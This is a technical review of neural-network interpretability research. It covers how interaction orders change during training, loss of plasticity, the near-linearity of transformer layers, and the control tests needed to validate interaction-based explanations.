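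Before training, most of the total interaction strength came from middle orders. In the first phase of training, the middle and high orders weakened and the low orders strengthened, until most networks had only the lowest-order interactions. In the second phase, interactions of gradually higher orders appeared. The gap between training and test loss stayed small during the first phase and widened soon after the second began. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, found the same pattern on similar networks and datasets. Both papers come from Quanshi Zhang's group.

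The phases match the loss gap partly by definition, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues set the boundary between them where the gap began to grow. The finding that most networks had only low-order interactions left at that point is more informative. Test accuracy kept rising during the second phase because the networks were learning useful interactions as well as overfitted ones, so the phase is not harmful in itself.

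The disappearance of the higher orders in the first phase also depends on how one measures strength. Ren, Zhang and colleagues set the salience cutoff at 3 per cent of the average gap between outputs on intact and fully masked inputs. If that gap grows during training, an interaction can drop below the cutoff without changing. They also divided the strengths by their average over all orders, so that growing outputs would not distort the comparison between checkpoints. Their plots therefore show which orders dominate, but not whether training removed the initial interactions or left them in place while others grew larger.

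### Why untrained networks favour middle orders

Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the initial pattern to how many sets of variables there are of each size. If the effects of all sets are random with the same spread, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of sets of that size, which for ten variables peaks at order five.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the noise is in the outputs. The variance of an effect then doubles with each added variable, and with ten variables the total peaks at order six instead of five. Neither assumption holds exactly, because an untrained network is a fixed function whose outputs on similar masked samples are probably related. But both lead to a peak in the middle, as in the measurements.

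Interactions that carry no information about the task should therefore peak at middle orders. This would also fit the middle-order interactions that Cheng and colleagues found after injecting non-generalizable patterns.

### A noise model of the two phases

Ren, Zhang and colleagues also propose a theory of both phases. They treat learning on one sample as a regression, in which the network is fitted to the finished network's outputs on all 2ⁿ masked versions of the sample. Noise in the weights disturbs each interaction, with variance 2^k σ² for an interaction among k variables. They assume that the noise level σ² falls during training.

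The best effects at a given noise level minimise

average squared error on masked samples + Σ over S of 2^|S| σ² w_S²,

where w_S is the effect of the set S. The second term penalises large effects, and the penalty doubles with each added variable. For example, a finished network might have two variables with an effect of 1 each, a pair effect of 1, and an output of 0 when both are masked. The table gives the effects that the formula predicts on the way there.

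| Noise level σ² | Effect of each variable | Effect of the pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this theory, the high-noise solution replaces the random initial interactions during the first phase. In the second phase, the interactions follow the solution as it changes with falling noise, so the higher-order interactions strengthen relative to the lower-order ones.

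The predicted distributions matched the measured ones well, but Ren, Zhang and colleagues chose σ² at each checkpoint to give the best match. They also took the target interactions from the finished network. The comparison therefore tests the shape of the distribution at each stage but not the timing. Because the theory takes a network's final interactions as given, it can't explain why one network ends up with transferable interactions and another with a nearly additive output.

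### Interactions that a second network shares

If the interactions added late in training are overfitted, they should be less common in a network trained on other images. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting the training images of Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) in half and training a VGG-16 network on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalizable if it was also salient in the second network, with the same sign.

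After 256 passes through the data, the second network shared more than 70 per cent of the first network's single-variable effect, but 32.75 per cent of its effect at order six. Across all orders, it shared 42.7 per cent of the positive effect and 31.6 per cent of the negative effect. After eight passes, most of the effect came from single variables and pairs, which already generalised well.

These figures need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance at each order. With ten variables, the second network might have salient effects for eight of the single variables. Even if their signs were random, they would match 40 per cent of the first network's single-variable effects. At order six there are 420 possible AND and OR effects. If 20 of them were salient in the second network, they would match only about 2 per cent of the first network's effects by chance. Relative to chance, sharing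 a third of the effect at order six is more impressive than sharing 70 per cent at order one.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated Zhou and colleagues' comparison of training and test images on four image classifiers, and again found that similarity fell at higher orders. Noise may also exaggerate this decline. Because noise in the dividends grows with order, similarity would fall somewhat even if a network treated training and test images alike.

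Two networks trained on different halves of Tiny-ImageNet may disagree because of their training images or their starting weights. Li and Zhang found that networks trained on the same data from different starting weights shared only a little over half of their full lists of interactions. Training two networks on the same half of Tiny-ImageNet would show how much of the disagreement comes from the images. Still, an ordinary classifier shared less than half of its total effect with a similar network trained on similar photographs. Failure to transfer is therefore a matter of degree, and most networks probably have some interactions that don't transfer.

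### How much a linear classifier explains

Independent evidence for a simple early stage comes from a group at Harvard. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. They use mutual information, I(F;Y), which measures in bits how much the network's predictions F reveal about the true labels Y. If L stands for the predictions of a linear classifier, the part of the network's success that L explains is

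μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

where I(F;Y|L) is what F still reveals about the labels to someone who already knows L.

For example, suppose there are two equally common classes, and the network F and the classifier L are each right 75 per cent of the time. I(F;Y) is 0.19 bits. If F and L always make the same prediction, F adds nothing to L, and L explains all of the network's success. If their errors are unrelated, F adds 0.14 bits, so L explains only 24 per cent. Any two classifiers that do better than chance will therefore overlap to some extent.

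Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on several two-class tasks, using plain gradient descent with small steps. One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network had become as informative as the best linear classifier, a linear classifier explained 80 per cent of its success, while a random classifier of equal accuracy explained 31 per cent. However, many linear classifiers perform equally well on this task, and the 80 per cent figure is for the one the researchers picked because it agreed best with the network.

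As training continued, the network's accuracy rose above that of any linear classifier, but the amount that L explained stayed about the same. The network seemed to keep what it had learned at first and add to it. An 18-layer ResNet went through similar stages when compared with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, although the stages were less distinct for the deeper comparison networks.

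This agrees with the proof of an early linear phase by Hu and colleagues, and with the low-order interactions at the end of the first phase. The middle-order interactions of untrained networks don't contradict it, because random outputs contain almost no information about the labels and don't affect μ. But μ depends only on the classes predicted for intact images. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that a network can agree with a linear classifier on most images and still have a very complex decision boundary. Such a network's outputs on masked images could contain many interactions.

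### Networks that fall to the level of a linear one

In these experiments, networks start out simple and become more complex. Under some conditions, a network instead loses much of its *plasticity*, its ability to learn from new data. This is different from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied this loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on long sequences of new tasks without restarting from scratch for each one.

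The main test was a sequence of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two ImageNet classes, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and the network made 250 passes through the training images. It had three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. At each change of task, the researchers reset only the weights leading into the two output neurons.

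On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had dropped to below or slightly above that of a linear network, depending on the step size. Because the tasks did not become harder, the networks must have become worse at learning. The linear baseline can't decline in this experiment, because all of a linear network's weights are reset for every task.

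Other experiments gave similar results. An 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-100, starting with five classes and adding five at a time until it had all 100, with earlier classes kept in the training data. It did better at first than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. On a small regression task whose inputs changed slowly, the error of networks with ReLU or tanh activations rose to that of a linear model.

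A network whose accuracy falls to that of a linear network has not necessarily collapsed to a linear model. Two classifiers can have equal accuracy and make different mistakes, and a network that scores below the linear baseline has not found the best linear classifier. Dohare and colleagues compared accuracies but did not compute interactions, so their networks may have had many interactions that were of little use. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a way to reinitialise networks partway through training, notes that linear networks do not lose plasticity. If so, a network that had only become linear could still learn each new task as well as a linear model can, which is another reason to treat the two outcomes separately.

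### Dead neurons, large weights and lost variety

Dohare and colleagues found that during the decline, more neurons became inactive, the weights grew, and the neurons' activity became less varied. They studied these changes on handwritten digits, creating each new task by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same new random order.

A ReLU neuron is *dead* if it outputs zero for every example. Its incoming weights then get zero gradient, so training can't change them. With one step size, up to 25 per cent of the neurons were dead after 800 tasks. Large weights can slow learning because they make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others.

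The *effective rank* measures the variety in a layer's activity. It is calculated from the activity's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent patterns. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give about 1.2. A network that starts a new task with a low effective rank has few distinct features to build on.

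The most successful remedy was *continual backpropagation*, which gives a few of the least useful neurons new random input weights during training. It sets their output weights to zero so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already computes. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it replaced about one neuron in the last layer every 200 steps, which was enough to prevent the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases, as did Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all weights and adds a little noise to them. Some standard tools made the problem worse, including the Adam optimiser, which left about 60 per cent of the neurons dead on the rearranged digits.

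Later work adds other possible causes. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that dead or duplicate neurons became more common as training accuracy fell, in four kinds of network including a vision transformer. Duplicate neurons compute the same feature, so they add no variety even when they are active. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) focuses on weight growth, which reduces the effective step size. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to a weight vector turns the vector by about 6 degrees if its length is 1, but by only 0.6 degrees if its length is 10. The proposed remedy is to raise the effective step size again during training.

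How fast the data change may matter too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that the abrupt task switches in most experiments are unrealistic, and finds much less loss of plasticity when the change is gradual. The slow regression task of Dohare and colleagues seems to show the opposite, but the two results need not conflict, because that task's inputs changed by sudden flips of single bits and the network had only five hidden neurons.

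### Are large transformers nearly linear?

Some researchers have argued that even large language models do much of their work linearly. A transformer passes the embedding of each token (a word or part of a word) through a series of layers. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a single matrix could turn the embeddings before a layer into those after it. If X and Y are the two sets of embeddings, centred and scaled to unit size, the score is

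1 − (the minimum over all matrices A of ‖XA − Y‖²).

A score of 1 means a linear map reproduces the layer perfectly on these tokens. The scores were close to 0.99 in models from several families, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM.

Residual connections explain much of this. A transformer layer adds its contribution G to its input X, so its output before rescaling is Y = X + G. Suppose G is a tenth the size of X and no linear map of X can predict any of it. The best linear map then copies X, and the score is 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99. A layer whose contribution is entirely non-linear can therefore look almost perfectly linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that the contributions were small, and the scores fell considerably when they removed the residual part.

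The average linearity score, with the residual part included, gradually fell during pretraining. Razzhigaev and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on each of four tasks, and reported those scores without the residual part. Linearity rose in all 28 cases, by between 0.004 and 0.382. Because the two results use different versions of the score, they don't show that fine-tuning reverses what happens in pretraining.

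In another experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues added a term to the training loss that made the embeddings of neighbouring layers more similar in direction. Surprisingly, this made the layers less linear. They hypothesise that the model compensated with more non-linear processing. With the added term, the score of a model with 650 million parameters rose from 43.3 to 46.1 on a set of language tasks. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the same linearity scores to models that handle both images and text, measuring the two kinds of token separately, with and without the residual part.

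### How nearly linear layers add up

A stack of exactly linear layers is also linear, but small departures from linearity can accumulate across layers. For example, a layer that multiplies positive numbers by 1.1 and leaves negative numbers unchanged has a linearity score above 0.999 on inputs with a bell-shaped distribution around zero. A stack of 24 such layers multiplies positive numbers by 1.1²⁴, or about 9.85, and leaves negative numbers unchanged. The whole stack scores only about 0.81, even though each layer scores above 0.999 on the numbers it receives.

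The interactions grow in the same way. Suppose the stack receives the sum of two inputs, 2 and −1, with baselines of zero. Their interaction is 1.1 − 2.2 + 1 + 0 = −0.1 after one layer and 9.85 − 19.70 + 1 + 0 = −8.85 after 24 layers. The output can therefore have strong interactions even when each layer has a near-perfect score.

The score is an average over many tokens, so it can also hide rare large errors. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear map made small errors on most tokens and very large ones on a few. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that these few tokens may strongly influence the model's behaviour.

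*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fits the best linear map to each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, and reports the R² of each fit. The table gives the values for the twelve blocks of GPT-2, numbered from 0.

| Block | R² | Block | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 8 | 0.22 |
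| 3 | 0.65 | 9 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 11 | 0.71 |

In one transformer, one feed-forward block is almost perfectly linear, while those in the middle of the network are far from linear. Pythia, a model with the same size and activation function, had a different pattern. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* concludes that training, not architecture, determines which blocks are linear. But the two models differ in other ways, such as how they encode word positions, so this comparison alone can't rule out architecture as a cause.

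*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tests how much the non-linearity in feed-forward layers matters by replacing the layers with linear maps. In GPT-2 Medium, 70 per cent of these layers could be replaced with an increase in perplexity of under 3 per cent, and at four layers the replacement improved the model. A small increase need not mean that the original layer was linear. A poor linear approximation may be good enough if the layer contributes little or later layers compensate for the error. The attention layers also remain non-linear, so the model is still far from linear.

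### Interactions in language models with long inputs

Masking experiments test the whole model, including attention. The best independent evidence on interactions in language models comes from the Berkeley group, whose explanations predicted outputs better when they included interactions than when they were additive. Kang and colleagues worked with up to about 1,000 input variables, while Butler and colleagues note that an earlier framework for computing interactions could handle only about 20.

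A text of 1,000 words has more than eight trillion possible sets of up to five words, too many for any method to test. Kang and colleagues instead choose masks that make the Fourier coefficients of many sets add together in groups. Because few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. They then shift the masks systematically, which flips the sign of a coefficient according to which words belong to its set. The pattern of signs identifies the set, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message. The method subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search. By their formula, this takes roughly 38,000 masked samples for 1,000 words.

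In one test, Kang and colleagues compared interactions in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, with human annotations from HotpotQA. The questions in this dataset require information from several Wikipedia articles, and annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues treated each sentence as an input variable and found that the model's strongest interactions tended to involve the marked sentences. This is a stronger check than reconstructing the model's outputs, because the annotators knew nothing about the model's interactions.

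A model can have nearly linear layers without being additive over its inputs. Llama models were among those with layer linearity scores close to 0.99, yet the answers of a Llama model depend on combinations of sentences.

The finding that most interactions involve fewer than five variables deserves more caution because Kang and colleagues set the code to correct five errors, which roughly limits the size of the sets the search can find. Their experiments also explain trained models one sample at a time, so they don't show whether interactions recur across samples or how they developed during training.

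### Correlates and causes

In the second phase, high-order interactions and the loss gap grow together across checkpoints, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other. Both could result from the network fitting individual samples. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave a small number of training samples wrong labels, the networks used interactions of much higher order for those samples than for the others. This is evidence that fitting exceptions produces high-order interactions. To find out whether the interactions themselves harm generalisation, one would have to suppress them during training and compare networks that fit the training data equally well.

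Dohare and colleagues tested remedies for loss of plasticity that change its suspected causes. Continual backpropagation worked, but it both reduced the number of dead neurons and preserved variety in the network's representations, so its success doesn't identify which change mattered. The less successful methods are more informative. On the rearranged digits, a penalty on large weights stopped their growth and reduced the loss of plasticity, even though neurons kept dying and the effective rank kept falling. Shrink and Perturb prevented almost all of the loss despite leading to a lower effective rank than ordinary training, so a low effective rank is not enough to cause the decline.

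Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, provides the clearest evidence that dead neurons, large weights and low effective rank do not fully explain loss of plasticity. Networks trained with it were similar to ordinary ones on all three measures but lost plasticity faster. Dohare and colleagues conclude that there must be other causes, which they did not identify.

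## What the failures show about networks that pass the tests

A high score for transferability or discrimination power is evidence that a network has learned shared patterns only if networks without such patterns usually score lower. Suppose 90 per cent of networks that have learned shared patterns pass a test, and 30 per cent of networks that have memorised their samples also pass. A pass then triples the odds that a network has learned shared patterns. If 90 per cent of the memorising networks pass as well, the result doesn't change the odds.

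The failure cases show that the scores can drop. In the wifi experiments, Li and Zhang used the same formula and architecture and changed only the training data. Corrupting the data lowered both coverage and discrimination power, so the formula alone can't explain the high scores on clean data. Part of the drop may have other causes, such as noise in the samples used for scoring.

The recoloured birds don't support the two tests in the same way, because a purely additive classifier may pass both. Passing them is therefore evidence against memorisation but not against a collapse to a linear model.

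### What matching and sparsity can show

Ren and colleagues name three properties that interactions should have if they faithfully represent patterns in the network: universal matching, sparsity, and transferability between samples. Universal matching holds for every function, so every network passes. Sparsity can fail, as it does for parity, but a linear model is sparser than most networks, and the extraction method is biased towards sparse results.

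Zhang and colleagues chose the AND and OR effects by minimising the sum of the effects' absolute values within the tolerance on masked outputs. This is a linear programme, which always has a best solution with no more non-zero effects than masked samples. Ten variables give 1,024 masked samples and 2,048 candidate effects, so the search can set half of the effects to zero for any outputs, including random numbers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective encourages sparsity and treat the number of remaining effects as an empirical question.

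The search alone cannot explain such a small number. A counting argument shows that if the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, even the best choice of 100 effects would almost certainly leave R² below about 0.75. The networks reached about 0.997, so their outputs under masking are far from random. However, a simple untrained function can be just as sparse.

Zhang and colleagues also found that sparsity stayed fairly stable across model sizes, which they interpret as an organising principle of what networks learn. However, the stability may be an artefact of the method. Every language model received ten words or phrases and went through the same search, with a cutoff scaled to its own outputs. These shared choices could produce similar sparsity in models that had learned very different things.

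An untrained network can also meet the two criteria for sparsity (monotonicity and smoothness). A linear model with random weights meets both whenever its contributions add up to a positive number.

### Does sparsity imply transferability?

Ren and colleagues claim that transferability between samples follows from universal matching and sparsity. They argue by contradiction: if different samples activated different salient interactions, the number of interactions in the network would be "explosively large". If this argument worked, nobody would need to measure transferability separately.

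The argument requires a limit on the total number of interactions across all samples. Neither property provides one, because both describe a single sample at a time. A network could use two interactions for one sample and two different ones for the next.

A lookup table can do this while meeting all three of Ren's conditions for sparsity. Suppose there are ten input variables, and the table assigns each sample one variable and one pair of variables at random. The output starts at 0, rises by 0.6 if the assigned variable is present, and rises by another 0.4 if both members of the assigned pair are present. With m variables kept, the average output is

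0.06m + 0.4 × m(m − 1)/90.

This average never falls as m grows, no interaction has more than two variables, and gradual loss holds with p = 1.44, within the range measured in language models. Each sample has only two non-zero effects out of 1,024, and these are always positive, so discrimination power is also perfect. But two samples have the same single variable in only 10 per cent of cases and the same pair in about 2 per cent.

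The argument would hold if the network's capacity were limited enough. For example, 50,000 samples with 50 salient interactions each have 2.5 million in total. A network that could store only 10,000 different interactions would have to use each one 250 times on average. But image classifiers can fit random labels for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, so their capacity for sample-specific detail seems to be large.

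The number of distinct interactions in these experiments is limited because the method identifies an interaction only by its set of variables. Ten variables have 1,024 sets, however many samples there are. If each sample had 30 salient sets picked at random, 100 samples would together use about 970 of the 1,024. Every sample would be sparse, but a small dictionary would cover few of the samples' salient sets.

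Accuracy on new samples is a better reason to expect transfer, since a lookup table can't classify samples it hasn't stored. But it doesn't guarantee that the same sets recur, so researchers have to measure transferability directly. For example, a network might detect eyeglasses from the left eye in one photograph and from the right eye in another, depending on the light.

According to Li and Zhang, such a measurement should find a small dictionary whose effects approximate the network's output for every sample in a class. But their coverage score counts sets and ignores the size of their effects. Suppose a sample has one set with an effect of 10 and nine sets with an effect of 1 each, and the dictionary contains only those nine. Coverage is 90 per cent, but the dictionary accounts for only 9 of the total effect of 19. Weighting each set by the absolute value of its effect would correct this.

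### Three missing controls

Li and Zhang compared the overlap between networks with the overlap between random sets of interactions. That baseline estimates the overlap expected if interactions had nothing to do with the inputs. But even an untrained network computes a function of its inputs, and samples of the same class resemble one another, so some overlap could arise without training. Three further controls would show how much of each score comes from training.

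A researcher could compare the trained network with several untrained copies that have random starting weights, computing every score with the same samples, baselines and cutoffs. If the untrained copies had nearly the same coverage and discrimination power, the trained network's scores would mostly reflect the similarity of the samples. Zhang's group has measured the orders of interactions in untrained networks, but those measurements don't show whether the interactions recur or discriminate.

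A linear model shows why this control matters. The effect of variable i is wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ). Replacing the trained weight with a random one can change the effect's size or reverse its sign in every sample at once, but it can't make the signs less consistent. The variable's discrimination power β therefore stays the same, apart from the influence of the cutoff.

Suppose that, within a class, one variable averages one standard deviation above its overall mean, and another is unrelated to the class. Their β values are about 0.84 and 0.50. An untrained model with weights of similar size scores their average, 0.67. A trained model that relies only on the first variable scores 0.84, so training accounts for 0.17 of that score, and the rest comes from the data and the scoring rule.

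Two untrained linear models with ten variables would also have an overlap γ close to 1, because nearly every variable would be salient in both. A variable's effect would have the same sign in both models only about half of the time. For their comparisons between networks, Zhang and colleagues added the requirement that shared interactions have the same sign, which would roughly halve this spurious overlap.

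In the wrong-label experiment, Li and Zhang randomised the labels of a portion of the training samples. The extreme case would be to randomise all the labels and train two networks until each fits nearly all of its own. Each network's labels should be drawn independently, so that the two networks share the inputs but not the classification.

The researcher would explain the log odds of one fixed class for all samples. If the explained output depended on each sample's random label, changing the label could reverse the sign of an effect even though the network processes the input in the same way. The researcher should then compute the scores twice, grouping samples once by their real class and once by their assigned label. High coverage and β within the real classes would count against the usual interpretation, because training did not require the network to distinguish those classes.

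Researchers should fit a logistic regression to the same data and score it on every measure they use for the deep network. As the earlier arithmetic shows, it is likely to do very well. If it matches or beats the deep network on coverage, overlap and discrimination, those scores don't show that the deep network has learned to combine variables. For tasks with more than two classes, researchers should explain both models through the log ratio of two classes' predicted probabilities, which adds no interactions between variables.

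The comparison would be more useful if researchers also computed the three scores using only interactions between two or more variables. A linear model has no such interactions. In a deep network, the restricted scores would show whether combinations of variables recur and discriminate when single variables are excluded. Each sample in the wifi data has only 128 masked versions, so all three controls would take little compute.

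### Control tests in other interpretability research

Controls of this kind have changed how researchers judge other methods. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its influence on a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's maps before and after replacing its weights with random ones, from the output layer downwards. They also compared maps from networks trained on real labels with those from networks trained on shuffled labels.

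A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests. Maps based on simple gradients did, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to highlight the image regions that matter for a class. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines, gave almost the same maps after the upper layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

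Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks confounds such comparisons. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to the object, so similar maps could be correct for both. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that uninformative, noisy maps can score well on the randomisation test. A method should be sensitive to training, but this sensitivity alone doesn't make its explanations correct.

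The same caution applies to interactions. Noise in an untrained network's masked outputs could produce many irregular interactions and lower that network's scores. The trained network would then look better by comparison, even if its interactions described it poorly.

Sparse autoencoders are a closer parallel because they also optimise for sparsity. They represent a network's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned collection. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to language models with random weights. An automated procedure described each feature in words and tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In many settings, these scores and the usual measures of reconstruction quality were similar to those for trained models.

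One possible explanation is that text is already structured before it reaches the model. Even a random transformer responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find features that correspond to particular words. The finding shows that a good average score isn't enough to establish that training produced a trained model's features, though it doesn't show that those features are meaningless. Images and tables are structured too, which is another reason to score interactions in untrained networks.

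The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has similar problems, since several methods give plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. They also stress identifiability, meaning whether the available measurements could single out one explanation.

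### Controls in a study of symbolic structure

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, also look for symbolic structure, but they examine a network's internal vectors instead of masking its inputs. They assume that a vector encodes a set of elements, called fillers, each bound to a position, called its role. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. They fit the formula

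W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are learned vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and W and b turn the sum into a vector of the right size. They then replace the network's own vectors with these approximations and check whether it still gives the right answer.

The method succeeded on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. It also succeeded on GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter language model, in six tasks from arithmetic to grammar. In the language model, the replacement lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points on average.

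McCoy and colleagues use several controls that research on interactions could adopt. Their null hypothesis gives every letter the same role, so its formula records which letters are present but not their order. This formula failed on all three list tasks, but it worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. The method can therefore detect that structure is absent when a task doesn't need it.

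Formulas with more adjustable numbers did not always fit better. A scheme that counted a letter's position from both ends had 21 roles, and it fit better on copying, reversing and interleaving than a scheme that defined a letter's role by its neighbours, which had 729.

The most instructive control by McCoy and colleagues used encoders with known structure. One encoder followed the formula exactly, and another had an unrelated random vector for every combination of letter and position. Both kept their random weights, and only their decoders were trained. The formula matched both encoders well on the combinations it was fitted to, although only the first was systematic. When the researchers left some combinations out of the fitting, the formula predicted them for the first encoder but failed completely for the second.

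Universal matching is uninformative on its own because the dividends match, by construction, the outputs they were calculated from. A similar but more informative test would average each interaction's effect over some samples of a class and use these averages to predict the masked outputs of a new sample. This prediction could fail, and it should fail badly for a network with sample-specific interactions.

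McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on the structure they found. They edited the vectors to, for instance, move an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS gave the expected new answer in 90.3 per cent of cases on average. They also applied edits designed for one sentence structure to sentences with another. When the task was to change a sentence's tense, matching edits worked in 98 to 100 per cent of cases and mismatched ones in 0 to 61 per cent.

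McCoy and colleagues think the structure is unlikely to be innate in these networks, but they don't test this directly because they report no controls with untrained copies. They could freeze an untrained encoder of the same architecture, train only a decoder on its encodings, and repeat the test with missing combinations. If the formula still predicted those combinations, the structure would come at least partly from the architecture.

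### Masked inputs and real inputs

Most of the outputs used to compute an interaction come from inputs unlike anything in the training data. With ten variables, the dividend of the full set combines 1,024 outputs, only one of which comes from the intact input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to masking in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When a network does worse on an altered image, the cause may be the missing information or the image's unfamiliar appearance, so they retrained the network on altered images before measuring its accuracy.

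Ren and colleagues defend masking by arguing that partly hidden objects are common in real applications, so a well-trained network should handle them. This argument is reasonable for a photograph in which a branch covers part of a bird, but less convincing for a motorbike whose wheel has shrunk to a point at its centre, or for a sentence in which an artificial vector replaces a word.

For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues masked features from an early layer instead of pixels. They divided these features into 25 blocks and selected the ten with the strongest average activation. To mask a block, they replaced its features with a fixed vector, which may be a combination that no photograph would produce. The other 15 blocks stayed visible in every masked sample, including the "fully masked" one, so an interaction between a selected block and one of these 15 appears as an effect of the selected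 block alone.

A small example shows what masking can reveal about behaviour outside the training data. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real data and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The functions x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ give the same output on every real input. The table shows explanations of their outputs at (1, 1) under two kinds of masking. The first sets a masked variable to 0, and the second replaces it with values that occur in real data together with the visible variables.

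| Function | Effects with a baseline of 0: x₁, x₂, pair | Effects with realistic values: x₁, x₂, pair |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| x₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| x₁x₂ | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |

The fixed baseline distinguishes the three functions only by using inputs that never occur. The realistic values avoid such inputs but give the same explanation for all three functions, because the effects now also reflect the correlation in the data. An engineer who wants to know how a network will behave when a sensor fails needs the fixed baseline, provided that it resembles the failure. Someone who wants to know what the network does on ordinary data may find the baseline's distinctions irrelevant.

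This could also help explain why networks trained on the same data shared only a little over half of their full lists of interactions. The data do little to constrain how a network behaves on masked inputs, so two networks can agree on real samples and still differ in their interactions. These differences are real properties of the networks, but they may have little effect in normal use.

### A description of the function or of the mechanism

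Several findings support the view that interactions are more than a convenient notation. A hundred interaction effects reproduce a network's outputs on all masked samples, and many of the same sets recur in other samples and other networks. Kang and colleagues found that the strongest interactions in a language model tended to involve the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Zhang and colleagues add that individual neurons don't transfer between networks in this way, and suggest that interactions may be a more fundamental aspect of what networks represent.

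Zhang and colleagues qualify that claim in the same paper, writing that AND and OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of a network's inference patterns. They describe their method as a projection of those patterns onto the space of interactions, and acknowledge that the result isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Two other papers, one by Li and Zhang and one by Ren and colleagues, conclude that it is still hard to call interactions the essential or ultimate explanation of a network.

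Some alternatives are already in use. The Berkeley group uses Fourier coefficients, which contain the same information as the Harsanyi dividends and can be sparse where the dividends are not. Changing the baseline, or how the output is divided into AND and OR parts, also changes the effects. All of these descriptions can match the same outputs exactly, so we can't tell from the outputs alone which one is correct.

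Interactions also can't identify the steps inside a network. One network might multiply x₁ by x₂ directly, while another computes

((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

The two expressions are equal for all inputs, so the networks have the same interactions for every sample and baseline. But one contains a multiplication and the other two squares and a subtraction. Only examining the internal activations could distinguish them.

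Whether a network "uses" an interaction therefore depends on what "uses" means. It can mean that the output depends jointly on certain variables under a stated kind of masking, which is exactly what the dividend measures. It can also mean that some part of the network detects the combination and passes on the result. Interactions are at best a reason to look for such a part, and editing the internal vectors, as McCoy and colleagues did, provides more direct evidence.

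### How to check an interaction-based explanation

Someone who receives such an explanation can check it in roughly this order, starting with the cheapest tests.

1. Find out which output the explanation decomposes, what the input variables are, and what replaces a masked variable. Look for parts of the input that were never masked.
2. Recompute the effects with another reasonable baseline. If the method searched for sparse effects, repeat the search from a different starting point. Be wary of interactions that disappear or change sign.
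3. Fit the best additive model to the same masked outputs. If it fits almost as well as the explanation, a single score for each variable may be enough.
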